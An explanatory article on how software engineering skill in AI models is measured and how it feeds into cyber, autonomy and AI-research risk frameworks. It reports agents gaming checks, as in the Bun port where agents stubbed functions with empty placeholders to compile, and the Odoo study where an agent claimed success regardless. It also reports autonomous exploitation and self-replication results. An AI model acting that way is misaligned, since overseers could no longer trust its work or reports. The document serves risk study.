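# Software engineering skill in AI systems and its role in cyber, laboratory, autonomy and AI research risks

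## Software engineering skill in AI systems and how it is measured

Software engineering skill is the ability to write, run, test, debug and maintain working programs, including large programs written by others. The AI systems discussed here are language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, including source code, and generate new text in response to a prompt. In 2021, a leading model could write a short function correctly about 30% of the time. By late 2026, programmers were using such models to rebuild programs of half a million lines. People who study the dangers of AI are also interested in this skill because attacks on computers use software, software controls laboratory robots, and researchers write software to build new AI systems.

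Software engineering is a broader skill than code generation, in which a model writes a single function from a description and doesn't have to consider any other code. Software engineering also includes finding the few relevant lines in a large program, changing them without breaking the code that depends on them, running the result, and working out from an error message what went wrong.

### How an agent fixes a bug

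A language model on its own only produces text. To do engineering work, it needs a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "open this file" or "run this command". The scaffold carries out the request and adds the output to the text the model reads next, and the model then writes another request. A model running in this loop is called an agent.

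In an invented example, a user reports that a program for tallying survey answers lists "Nurse" twice in its results table, with two different counts. The agent searches the code for the function that builds the table, opens the file, and prints a few rows of raw data. Some of the answers end in a stray space. The agent writes down a hypothesis, that the program counts "Nurse" with and without the space as separate answers, and edits the tallying function to strip the spaces. Then it runs the project's tests. The test for the table passes, but another fails because the spreadsheet export still uses the raw answers and its rows no longer match the table's. In response, the agent undoes its edit, strips the spaces where the program imports the answers, and runs the tests again. They all pass, and it stops.

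Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a small experiment by journalists at the news site VentureBeat, who planted five kinds of fault in a real program of about 8,400 lines. They gave four models three attempts at each kind, with at most 70 tool calls per attempt. Every model repaired the simplest fault every time; its cause and symptom were in the same part of the code. No model repaired the hardest, in which two separate faults masked each other. Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts, and the far cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 4. Fifteen attempts per model are too few to rank models with similar scores, but the models differed on faults whose symptoms appear far from their cause, as a programmer would expect.

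### From single functions to whole programs

Researchers measure software engineering skill with coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark HumanEval along with Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. HumanEval has 164 short problems, each giving the model the name of a Python function and a brief description. Unit tests (small automatic checks, 7.7 per problem on average) determine whether the answer works. Running the code mattered because the usual alternative was to compare the model's text with a reference solution, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. The problems varied widely in difficulty. Codex had a 0.9 chance of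 passing with a function that adds one to every number in a list, but a 0.005 chance with one that decodes a string scrambled in groups of three characters, even though the prompt included the encoding function.

A model's answers differ from one run to the next, so the score needs a rule for repeated tries. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers passes all the tests. To estimate it, a tester collects n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

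pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-answer draws that contain only failures. Suppose a model gives five answers and two of them are correct. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For k = 2 there are ten possible pairs, three of which contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 0.64, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

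Codex scored 28.8% at pass@1 and 70.2% at pass@100. Much of the gain from extra attempts depends on having tests to identify a correct answer. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one answer each. Using the unit tests to choose from 100 answers raised the figure to 77.5%, while choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest average probability raised it to only 44.5%. A mediocre model can therefore be very useful to anyone who can generate many answers and test them automatically, whatever the program is for.

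Short tests like these no longer distinguish between strong models. On SvelteBench, one developer's pass@1 test for the Svelte web framework, 31 models had perfect scores in October 2026. They included Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, while Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest, scored 93.3%.

SWE-bench, which a Princeton group published in 2024, tests models on problems from existing software projects. The model receives a code repository and the text of a problem report from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss their code. It must produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the files. A scoring program then runs the project's tests. The patch succeeds if the tests that the original human fix repaired now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The full set has 2,294 problems, according to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's survey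 of the scores, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that human reviewers checked. Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% on Verified in June 2026, close enough to the maximum that faults in the tests begin to matter. SWE-bench Pro requires longer changes, usually spread over several files. The same model scored 80.3% on Pro, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

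Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of tasks than repairing a repository. The agent gets a command line on an isolated computer and an instruction, for example to compile an old program or repair a server's settings, and a script checks the state in which the agent leaves the machine. The score depends on both the model and the harness, which is the name for the scaffold when it is part of a test. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on version 2.1, but the same model scored about 81% in Anthropic's harness, as R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) notes. The top score on that version was 91.9%, from GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that runs several agents together. Scores fell again on version 3.0, where Claude Opus 5 led with 43.5%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Because the versions differ so much in difficulty, a score means little without its version number. Artificial Analysis'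 *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* has since added version 4.1, which has 66 tasks, to its coding index.

### MirrorCode and the time horizon

The largest tasks are in MirrorCode, which the research institute Epoch AI built with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The agent must rebuild a program from scratch without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original program and is given the documentation and some example tests. The 25 target programs range from Unix utilities to interpreters and compression tools. To count as a solution, the rebuilt program must reproduce the original's output exactly on all of its tests, which number in the hundreds or thousands. About a third of the tests are hidden from the agent so that it can't pass by storing the right answers in a table.

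In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, a range wide enough to show how rough such estimates are. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so gotree still counts as unsolved under the strict rule that every test must pass.

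The best score at the benchmark's launch in June 2026 was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 achieved this score and that every model failed the most complex programs. The developers, quoted in Clark (2026), estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is a concern because most of the target programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on others that did, so recall probably does not explain most of the result, though Epoch AI does not rule out that it helped.

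Percentages on different benchmarks have no common unit. METR supplies one by measuring tasks in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may take ten minutes or a day. Its horizon at an 80% success rate will be shorter.

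The method needs tasks long enough that the model sometimes fails, and these are running out. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original measure took people eight hours or less, and even the expanded set was nearly saturated by early 2026.

### Where ability stands in late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, along with benchmark scores. On FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's test of whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source project, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). On FrontierSWE v2, another test of programming agents, the same three models scored 69.9%, 65.5% and 61.2%. Fable 5.1 had scored 56.3% on that test, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum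 ahead of IPO*.

These are a developer's figures about its own product, and Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon on FrontierCode. More effort does not always raise scores. At its maximum setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did at the next setting down.

Tests built from work where AI tools disappointed people give a less favourable picture of their skill. Researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities searched 26,314 real programming sessions for cases where users had to rephrase a request repeatedly or undo the tool's changes by hand. They turned these into 273 tasks with 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the best of ten models, met 69.9% of the criteria on average but satisfied every criterion in only 26.4% of the tasks. With eight or nine criteria per task, a patch can be mostly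 right and still leave the job unfinished. On tasks that required linked changes across a whole repository, the model satisfied every criterion in 17.9% of cases. Because of how the tasks were selected, they are harder than ordinary programming work.

Results on private code are similar. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses codebases licensed from companies, which should not be in any model's training data. The best-scoring model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts, though this figure is approximate because the benchmark has only ten tasks. Current models nearly always fix a well-described bug in a public Python project, but they fully complete between a quarter and a half of the changes in these more demanding tests.

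### A real project: Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, but translating Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig by hand would have stopped other work for about a year. Sumner has a conflict of interest because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

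Sumner first spent about three hours with the model writing a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones, then tested the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two more looked for faults after seeing only the changes and not the first agent's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. None of the first draft ran. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and worked through before turning to Bun's test suite. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

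Sumner mostly watched the process and repaired it. Early on, agents ran commands that disrupted one another's unfinished work, so he had to forbid them. When he wanted every component to compile, agents replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to reject these workarounds.

The Rust port passed every test on all six platforms, with more than a million individual assertions, but still contained 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now did not. Sumner's team has since fixed them. One occurred because a necessary step was inside a check that runs in every Zig build but that Rust leaves out of release builds. The port is nonetheless in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in a released copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

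The project gave the agent conditions that few others offer: a working original to copy, a test suite that did not depend on the programming language, a compiler that pointed to errors line by line, and the program's creator directing the work. In its November release, Anthropic describes a less tightly specified project, in which Fable 5.2 used over 1,000 subagents to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder in eight days. That account is the company's own, and a prototype does not have many users to find its faults.

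Breaking into a network, running an experiment on a laboratory robot, keeping an agent in operation and training a new model all involve writing and repairing programs. They differ in how soon mistakes become apparent, and each also requires things that programming cannot supply. What are those things, and what does software engineering skill contribute to each activity? Do rising scores on coding benchmarks give early warning of danger in all of them, or only in some?

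## Hazard analyses of code-writing models, from Codex to the first safety frameworks

OpenAI's 2021 paper introducing Codex includes a hazard analysis, a procedure that engineers use for aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. Analysts list the ways a system could contribute to harm, then judge how serious and how likely each one is. Nobody had a long record of how code-writing models fail, so the researchers started from what Codex could do and used its coding ability as the main evidence of how dangerous it was.

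### The tests behind the Codex judgement

Much of the analysis concerns people who use Codex in good faith. Chen and colleagues worried that beginners would accept code that looked right but wasn't. They also tested how Codex responds to flawed code in its prompt by placing three solved examples before each HumanEval problem. Codex wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after correct ones, even when the prompt told it to write correct code. The gap was wider in larger models.

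To assess the risk of malicious use, the team tried to use Codex as an attacker might. Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs, but it could write components for a larger malicious system. It struggled with injection payloads, which are inputs worded so that a database or command line runs them as commands. However, it easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a folder and its subfolders, which both backup software and ransomware can use.

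The team also had Codex look for vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker could abuse. They compared it with static analysis tools, which check source code for known kinds of mistakes without running it. These tools are good at finding simple flaws but bad at finding ones that depend on what the program is for, such as a payroll system that lets any employee approve a pay rise. The team found no case in which Codex gave better or faster results than the tools. Chen and colleagues nonetheless expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding the flaws that the tools miss.

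Other tests dealt with harm that a programmer might introduce by accident. Attackers sometimes publish a harmful package under a slight misspelling of a popular package's name. Codex rarely suggested such packages on its own, but when the team typed the start of a misspelled name, it completed the misspelling. In about 30,000 samples of code for setting up encryption, Codex often chose settings that cryptographers agree are unsafe, and larger models did not clearly do better.

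Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development" because they found Codex no more efficient or effective than the conventional tools attackers already had. They thought malware that keeps rewriting itself to evade scanners that look for known code might be an exception, since a model that gives a different answer on every run could help with that. They also talked to professional threat analysts and watched online forums, where they saw enthusiasm for code-writing models but no mention of using them for malware.

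The paper describes most of the attack tests without giving success rates, so they are weaker evidence than the HumanEval results. A separate experiment on long instructions supports the conclusion better. Chen and colleagues built synthetic problems from 13 simple text operations, such as removing every third character, and asked Codex to apply several in a row. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, five more operations would cut it by a factor of 32 to 243. A human programmer who can combine two such operations can combine ten. Chen and colleagues used this weakness in their hazard assessment. It is relevant because a working attack has many parts that depend on one another.

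### Capability first, then hazards

The following year, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, set out the full procedure they had developed at OpenAI. A conventional risk assessment relies on the analyst knowing roughly what the machine can do and how it fails. Nobody knew this about language models, so the procedure begins by evaluating their capabilities.

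Existing coding tests varied the problem and checked the program. Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to vary the request, from a tight description of one function up to a statement of what a whole system is for. A tight description leaves few decisions open. With a broad one, the model has to work out the intermediate requirements before it can write any code. They also listed kinds of reasoning that experienced programmers need whatever language they write in, and tried Codex on each:

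- **Variable dependencies.** Codex coped with two or three interacting variables and struggled with four or more, even when the request was short.
- **Behaviour over time.** It could usually follow a simple rule, such as never dividing by zero or stopping a loop at the right moment. It failed on more complex or unusual ones.
- **Concurrency.** When several processes run at once, they can overwrite each other's data unless the program coordinates them. Codex never got this right at any level of description.
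- **System architecture.** It did best on problems that fit in one function or module, and struggled when it had to divide the work among several. The requirements for an aircraft were far out of reach.
- **Control of secret information.** Codex lacked even the building blocks for cryptographic programs that must not leak secrets.

These are expert judgments of the model's output, and Khlaaf and colleagues found that whether an answer was correct often depended on a single word in the prompt. Still, the list is a better guide to danger than a HumanEval percentage because it shows what would have to improve before Codex could build a large system. It also records that Codex sometimes wrote small helper functions, which the researchers thought might be an early sign of the ability to structure bigger programs.

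In the second stage, the analysts look for hazards in each of several areas in turn, including how people apply the model, how far its behaviour departs from what users intend, the design of the product around it, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They rate the severity of each hazard from 1 (catastrophic, able to cause death or irreversible environmental damage) to 4 (minor, with no lasting harm). They also rate its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), using a scale from a US Department of Defense safety standard. The letter and number together form a risk index, which determines who may accept the risk.

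| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3: major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
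| 4: minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means that the operator must stop and fix the problem immediately. For an "undesirable" risk, upper management decides whether to accept it.

### The weapons entry

One of the three example entries that Khlaaf and colleagues published covers safety-critical and weapons systems. In it, someone gives Codex a high-level specification for an aerospace or weapons system, and the model successfully writes some of its functions. The severity is 1 because states or political groups could then build such systems more easily, and civilians or soldiers could die. The researchers rated the probability E because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. A risk rated 1E is acceptable with management review.

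If the model improves and nothing else changes, deaths remain as serious as before, so only the probability part of the rating can change. Moving the hazard from improbable to remote changes the index from 1E, which a manager can sign off, to 1D, which upper management must decide whether to accept. If the probability rises one more step, to occasional, the index becomes 1C and the operator must stop the service. The low probability rests entirely on what Codex could not do, so better coding would remove the only stated reason for it. Khlaaf and colleagues give no rule for how much better the coding must be to change an E to a D.

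The entry also lists two controls, limits on how many requests a user can make and limits on the generation of helper functions, which change the rating to 3E. The lower severity is odd, because the controls make the code harder to obtain but do not make a finished weapon less deadly. One would expect the probability to fall and the severity to stay at 1. Perhaps the analysts changed the severity because the probability was already at the bottom of the scale. Since 3E falls in the same band as 1E, the controls do not alter the immediate decision. They do give the operator more warning, because from 3E the probability must rise four steps, to frequent, before the risk becomes unacceptable.

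By contrast, Khlaaf and colleagues rated biased code and Codex's tendency to produce more bugs when given buggy code at 2B, which means unacceptable without controls. The most urgent hazards published in 2022 were therefore those ordinary users would encounter every week, while weapons ranked lower because Codex wasn't capable enough.

The paper also lists faster development of neural networks as a hazard. Chen and colleagues had already noticed that Codex could write the routine parts of machine learning code, such as loading a standard image dataset, well enough for a user to correct the rest. Khlaaf and colleagues were concerned that this would make disinformation, deepfakes, surveillance and facial recognition cheaper. As a long-term remedy, they suggested removing from the training data the software libraries that speed up these uses. They did not discuss a model that helps to build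 its own successor.

### From a type of model to types of harm

A hazard analysis for "code synthesis models" makes sense only while such models are a distinct class. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, wrote code, essays and legal arguments, and the company organised its risk assessment by subject. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which accompanied the release, lists 12 risk areas, including disinformation, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviors", but coding is not one of them.

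More than 50 outside experts contributed to the assessment, and several of their findings concern programming. Security specialists found that GPT-4 could explain vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for it to read, but that it was poor at building exploits, the working programs that take advantage of them. As with Codex, the assessment compared the model with existing tools, and it found that GPT-4 was no better than those tools for breaking into systems. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably couldn't yet.

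Khlaaf and colleagues based the whole probability in their 2022 entry on what the model could write. In its section on weapons, OpenAI's GPT-4 assessment instead treats information as one of several requirements, since a would-be weapon maker also needs materials and laboratory equipment that are hard to obtain. The assessment doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to meet all these requirements.

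Later in 2023, in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI named the severe risks it meant to track: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion, and autonomous replication. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, gives each category four risk levels, from low to critical, and widens autonomous replication to "model autonomy". Under the framework, the company may release a model only if the model's risk after safeguards is medium or below in every category, and may continue developing it only if that risk is high or below.

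OpenAI gave three practical reasons for the division: abilities in different fields may improve at different rates, each field needs its own experts to design tests, and extra training or special prompts may bring out one dangerous ability but not another. It also acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact. Software engineering skill, for example, appears in several of them.

OpenAI's framework mentions programming most explicitly under autonomy. A model with basic scaffolding reaches medium risk if it can complete well-specified coding tasks in a small, artificial repository. To reach high risk, it must carry out open-ended machine learning work in a real production codebase that would be a significant step towards a model improving itself. OpenAI's example is a code change that trains a new model to edit codebases better. The critical level includes models that can do AI research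 entirely by themselves, or survive and copy themselves in the outside world. The framework therefore places both AI research and self-replication under autonomy and treats programming as a step towards each.

The cybersecurity levels are based on how a model's programming skill could be used in attacks. A model is rated low only if it helps solely with non-programming work such as translation and cannot carry out parts of an attack. A medium rating means that it greatly increases a professional's productivity, for instance by halving the time needed to turn a known exploit into an attack. A model rated high can develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. The CBRN levels do not measure coding, although a model at the critical level could use laboratory equipment to carry out the entire production of a weapon, which would involve software.

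The two coding levels under autonomy are far apart. Repairing a large public project, as in SWE-bench, is much harder than working in a toy repository but is still not original machine learning research. A model could therefore become an excellent general programmer and remain at medium, where OpenAI may release it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework overall but objected in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the threshold for high autonomy seemed too high. His objection is reasonable for anyone who hoped coding scores would trigger early precautions.

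OpenAI also switched from rating severity combined with probability, as Khlaaf and colleagues had done, to rating capability alone in its 2023 levels. The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defines as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. It has no separate scale for how likely an attack is, so analysts no longer have to guess at potential attackers' intentions. However, it has no tracked categories for bugs and biased code, which had the worst published ratings in 2022.

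Anthropic and Google DeepMind divided the risks differently from OpenAI. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that either substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous capabilities. Programming mattered mainly to the autonomy condition. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had separate categories for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, which OpenAI had included under autonomy. Anthropic's October 2024 revision came closest to treating software engineering skill as a warning sign in itself. It set a checkpoint, below its threshold for automated AI research, for models that can do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

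The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports all of OpenAI's main coding scores for the model under the category of autonomy. GPT-4o solved 19% of SWE-bench problems at the first attempt. On the coding questions OpenAI uses to interview researchers, at least one of 100 answers was correct 95% of the time. Yet it completed none of 100 trials of the replication tasks, such as loading an open-source language model onto a rented server, and none of ten trials on METR's machine learning tasks. A developer looking only at the interview questions would have badly overestimated how close GPT-4o was to operating alone, even allowing for the 100 attempts.

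### Which early judgements held

Chen and colleagues' conclusion about malware was sound for Codex, and they explicitly limited it to the model's capability at the time. Experts' comparable finding in 2023, that GPT-4 was poor at exploiting flaws, was soon out of date. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes a GPT-4 agent that exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws, failing on only two, while GPT-3.5, several open models and two standard security tools exploited none. The agent probably succeeded in part because it could use tools and act on the results. It had a description of each flaw, so the test does not show that it could discover flaws by itself. Newer models are more capable still. OpenAI's scores on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high"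 cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the safety risks of software written by artificial intelligence*, made a less cautious forecast than the Codex paper. He thought Codex was unlikely to improve at overtly malicious code because programmers share so little of it publicly. That reasoning holds only if models must learn attacks from examples. But an exploit is a program, and a model that writes and debugs programs well can produce one from a description of the flaw. Models did improve at attacking, so the shortage of public malware was weak protection.

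The finding on self-replication no longer holds either. By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* had reported that models, including one that anyone can download, copied themselves between test machines without human help. Downloadable models are also a problem for the early controls, because request limits, filters and monitoring work only when people use a model through its developer's service. Chen and colleagues had already noticed that the enthusiasm on the forums was for freely available models.

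Khlaaf and colleagues' warning about over-reliance has held up well. They feared code that appears correct but does not do what the user wanted. The empty placeholders in the Bun project, which compiled but did nothing, were an example.

The 1E rating for weapons systems is harder to settle. The stated reason for it was that Codex could do only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Agents that can translate a program the size of Bun are no longer limited to narrow tasks, but their tasks are often still tightly specified, since in both Bun and MirrorCode they had a working original to copy. Anthropic's prototype operating system is some evidence that models can work with less specification. Analysts could no longer justify the E for the original reason, but to choose another letter they would also need to know who could obtain the hardware, test it and find the specialists, which coding tests don't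 measure.

Khlaaf and colleagues were right to list faster neural network development as a hazard, even though their evidence was a model that could write routine code. They expected the harm to come from other people using it to make deepfakes and surveillance cheaper. Within 18 months, OpenAI had added the ability to speed up AI development to its criteria for high and critical risk, and it described the danger as an AI system that improves itself faster than people can react.

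## Why one skill serves several kinds of hazardous task

Software engineering skill is an enabling capability, an ability that several kinds of harmful task require but isn't harmful in itself. When OpenAI sorted its risks by subject in 2023, programming appeared in several of the categories.

### Acting through code

Many machines and services have a programmable interface, a set of commands that other programs can send them. An agent limited to ready-made tools can do only what the toolmakers planned for. For example, a bank's agent with one tool for reading a balance and another for transferring money can't search last year's payments for duplicates. An agent that writes its own programs can send any command the interface accepts and combine commands in ways nobody planned.

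Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, tested a coding agent on the records of a fictional company in Odoo, a program that firms use to manage orders, stock and staff. The agent had a command line, the database login and short examples of five kinds of record, but no full manual and no tools built for Odoo. Using the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reliably scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as finding the cheapest supplier or issuing an invoice. In an earlier experiment that they cite, agents that acted by writing Python also did better on non-coding tasks than agents that chose from ready-made tools.

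Running a program also produces error messages and test results that guide the agent's next attempt. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of such feedback, treats crash reports from fuzzers as a different kind. A fuzzer feeds a program unusual inputs until it crashes, so the agent learns which input breaks the program, not just that it failed.

How much an agent needs this feedback depends on the problem. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, had agents repair 200 SWE-bench bugs, with and without the ability to run the project's code. For two commercial agents with 2025 models, the repair rate was only 1.25 percentage points lower when they couldn't run the code, which could be chance. They nearly always found the right file by reading, and more than half of their repairs took a single edit. But these were clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects. The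 agents in the Bun translation worked from the compiler's error messages and would not have got far by reading alone.

Feedback is also only as reliable as the check that produces it. Lin and colleagues found that between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the agents' own checks. Ivanov and colleagues saw a similar problem in their harder tasks. An agent told to order only from American suppliers chose companies with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database had a field for the country. The code ran without an error because Odoo doesn't check orders against a policy that exists only in the agent's instructions. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the job. A program that runs a laboratory robot can likewise carry out the wrong procedure without producing an error.

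Once a program works, its owner can save it, call it from other programs, run it on a thousand machines or give it to someone who couldn't have written it. Skill with a pipette can't be copied this way, because each person has to learn it. One agent wrote one program to test another. It had to write a decompressor on a computer without the standard compression tool, so it first wrote a compressor to produce test files, then checked that its decompressor recovered the originals.

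### Training against tests

Automatic checks also make programming well suited to reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a task several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and the model is adjusted to make attempts like the better ones more likely. A computer can score a program by running tests, whereas a person or another model has to judge each attempt at an essay or a business plan. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used the simplest rule, in which a program gets 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

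This rule gets little out of difficult tasks. The procedure learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when they all fail or all pass. If each of n attempts has probability q of passing, this happens with probability

qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ

With eight attempts and a 10% chance of passing each one, the model learns nothing from the task 43% of the time. With a 5% chance, this rises to 66%.

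Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, gave partial credit instead. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits if such training works. Their reward is the share of requested checks that an attempt passes, but it drops to zero if the attempt breaks anything that worked before. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 existing tests earns nothing. The agent never sees the tests for the new behaviour, so it has to work out what to check.

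Training on 1,700 such tasks improved Kimi K2.7 Code, a model that anyone can download, on all six outside benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, where the agent builds complete systems over several hours, it completed 5 of the 20 tasks, up from 1, although none of the training tasks were that long.

Many of the untrained model's failures were near misses. On DeepSWE, which tests whether agents can add new features to existing software, the median failed run passed 86% of the relevant tests. In one case the model built almost everything on a list of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put them where the instructions said. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned better habits for finishing work, such as testing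 what the user asked for and not just what it had built. They based this on tasks that only the trained model solved, which are the ones most likely to show improved habits.

The method applies to any task that a computer can score, including harmful ones, but errors in the scoring also affect what the model learns. *ExecCritic* (2026) cites audits of SWE-bench in which patches passed the tests but still behaved wrongly. A model rewarded for such patches learns to produce more of them.

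### Whether coding practice improves other abilities

If training on code also taught a model chemistry or persuasion, coding scores would help in assessing even dangers that involve little software. Early work gave this idea some support. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared models after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge general collection of text. A model trained partly on code did better on most reasoning tests than one about five times its size trained only on ordinary language. Later studies disagreed, and some of the experiments reviewed in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) changed both the share of code and the total amount of training data, which makes their results hard to interpret.

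*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared pretraining mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Small models trained on more code did worse on questions about everyday physical events and somewhat better on questions about social situations. Three mixtures are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result gives no reason to expect that training on code teaches a model how things behave in a laboratory.

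The evidence from reinforcement learning is also mixed. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained a Llama 3 model only on records of past software changes, and the model improved on five other kinds of task. Three of these involved code, but the other two were mathematics and general language understanding. In *daVinci-Dev* (2026), training on software engineering data also raised scores on difficult science questions.

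*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found much less transfer in a broader comparison. It used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 downloadable models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models trained only on code gained an average of 9.49 points on code and 15.44 on mathematics. But models trained on code, mathematics or both lost 0.27 points on a group of tests covering medicine, law and finance. Hu and colleagues also trained a small model on 40,000 coding problems, and it became significantly worse on that group. Results varied greatly between models, and none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the best current systems may behave differently.

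Experiments by Cheng and colleagues may partly explain this. Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other fields, but mostly needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles and questions about tables. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning easily brings out what a model learned in pretraining, but that models need direct training to learn less familiar skills. If so, training on code won't give a model specialist knowledge it never had.

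Training on other kinds of work can also improve programming. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and planning schedules, none of them programming. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, and the share of runs in which it used a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. They think it became better at long tasks in general, including keeping track of the goal and checking the result. The result comes from one model and one training run, again at Surge AI, and the model was first trained to imitate thousands of successful runs by a stronger model.

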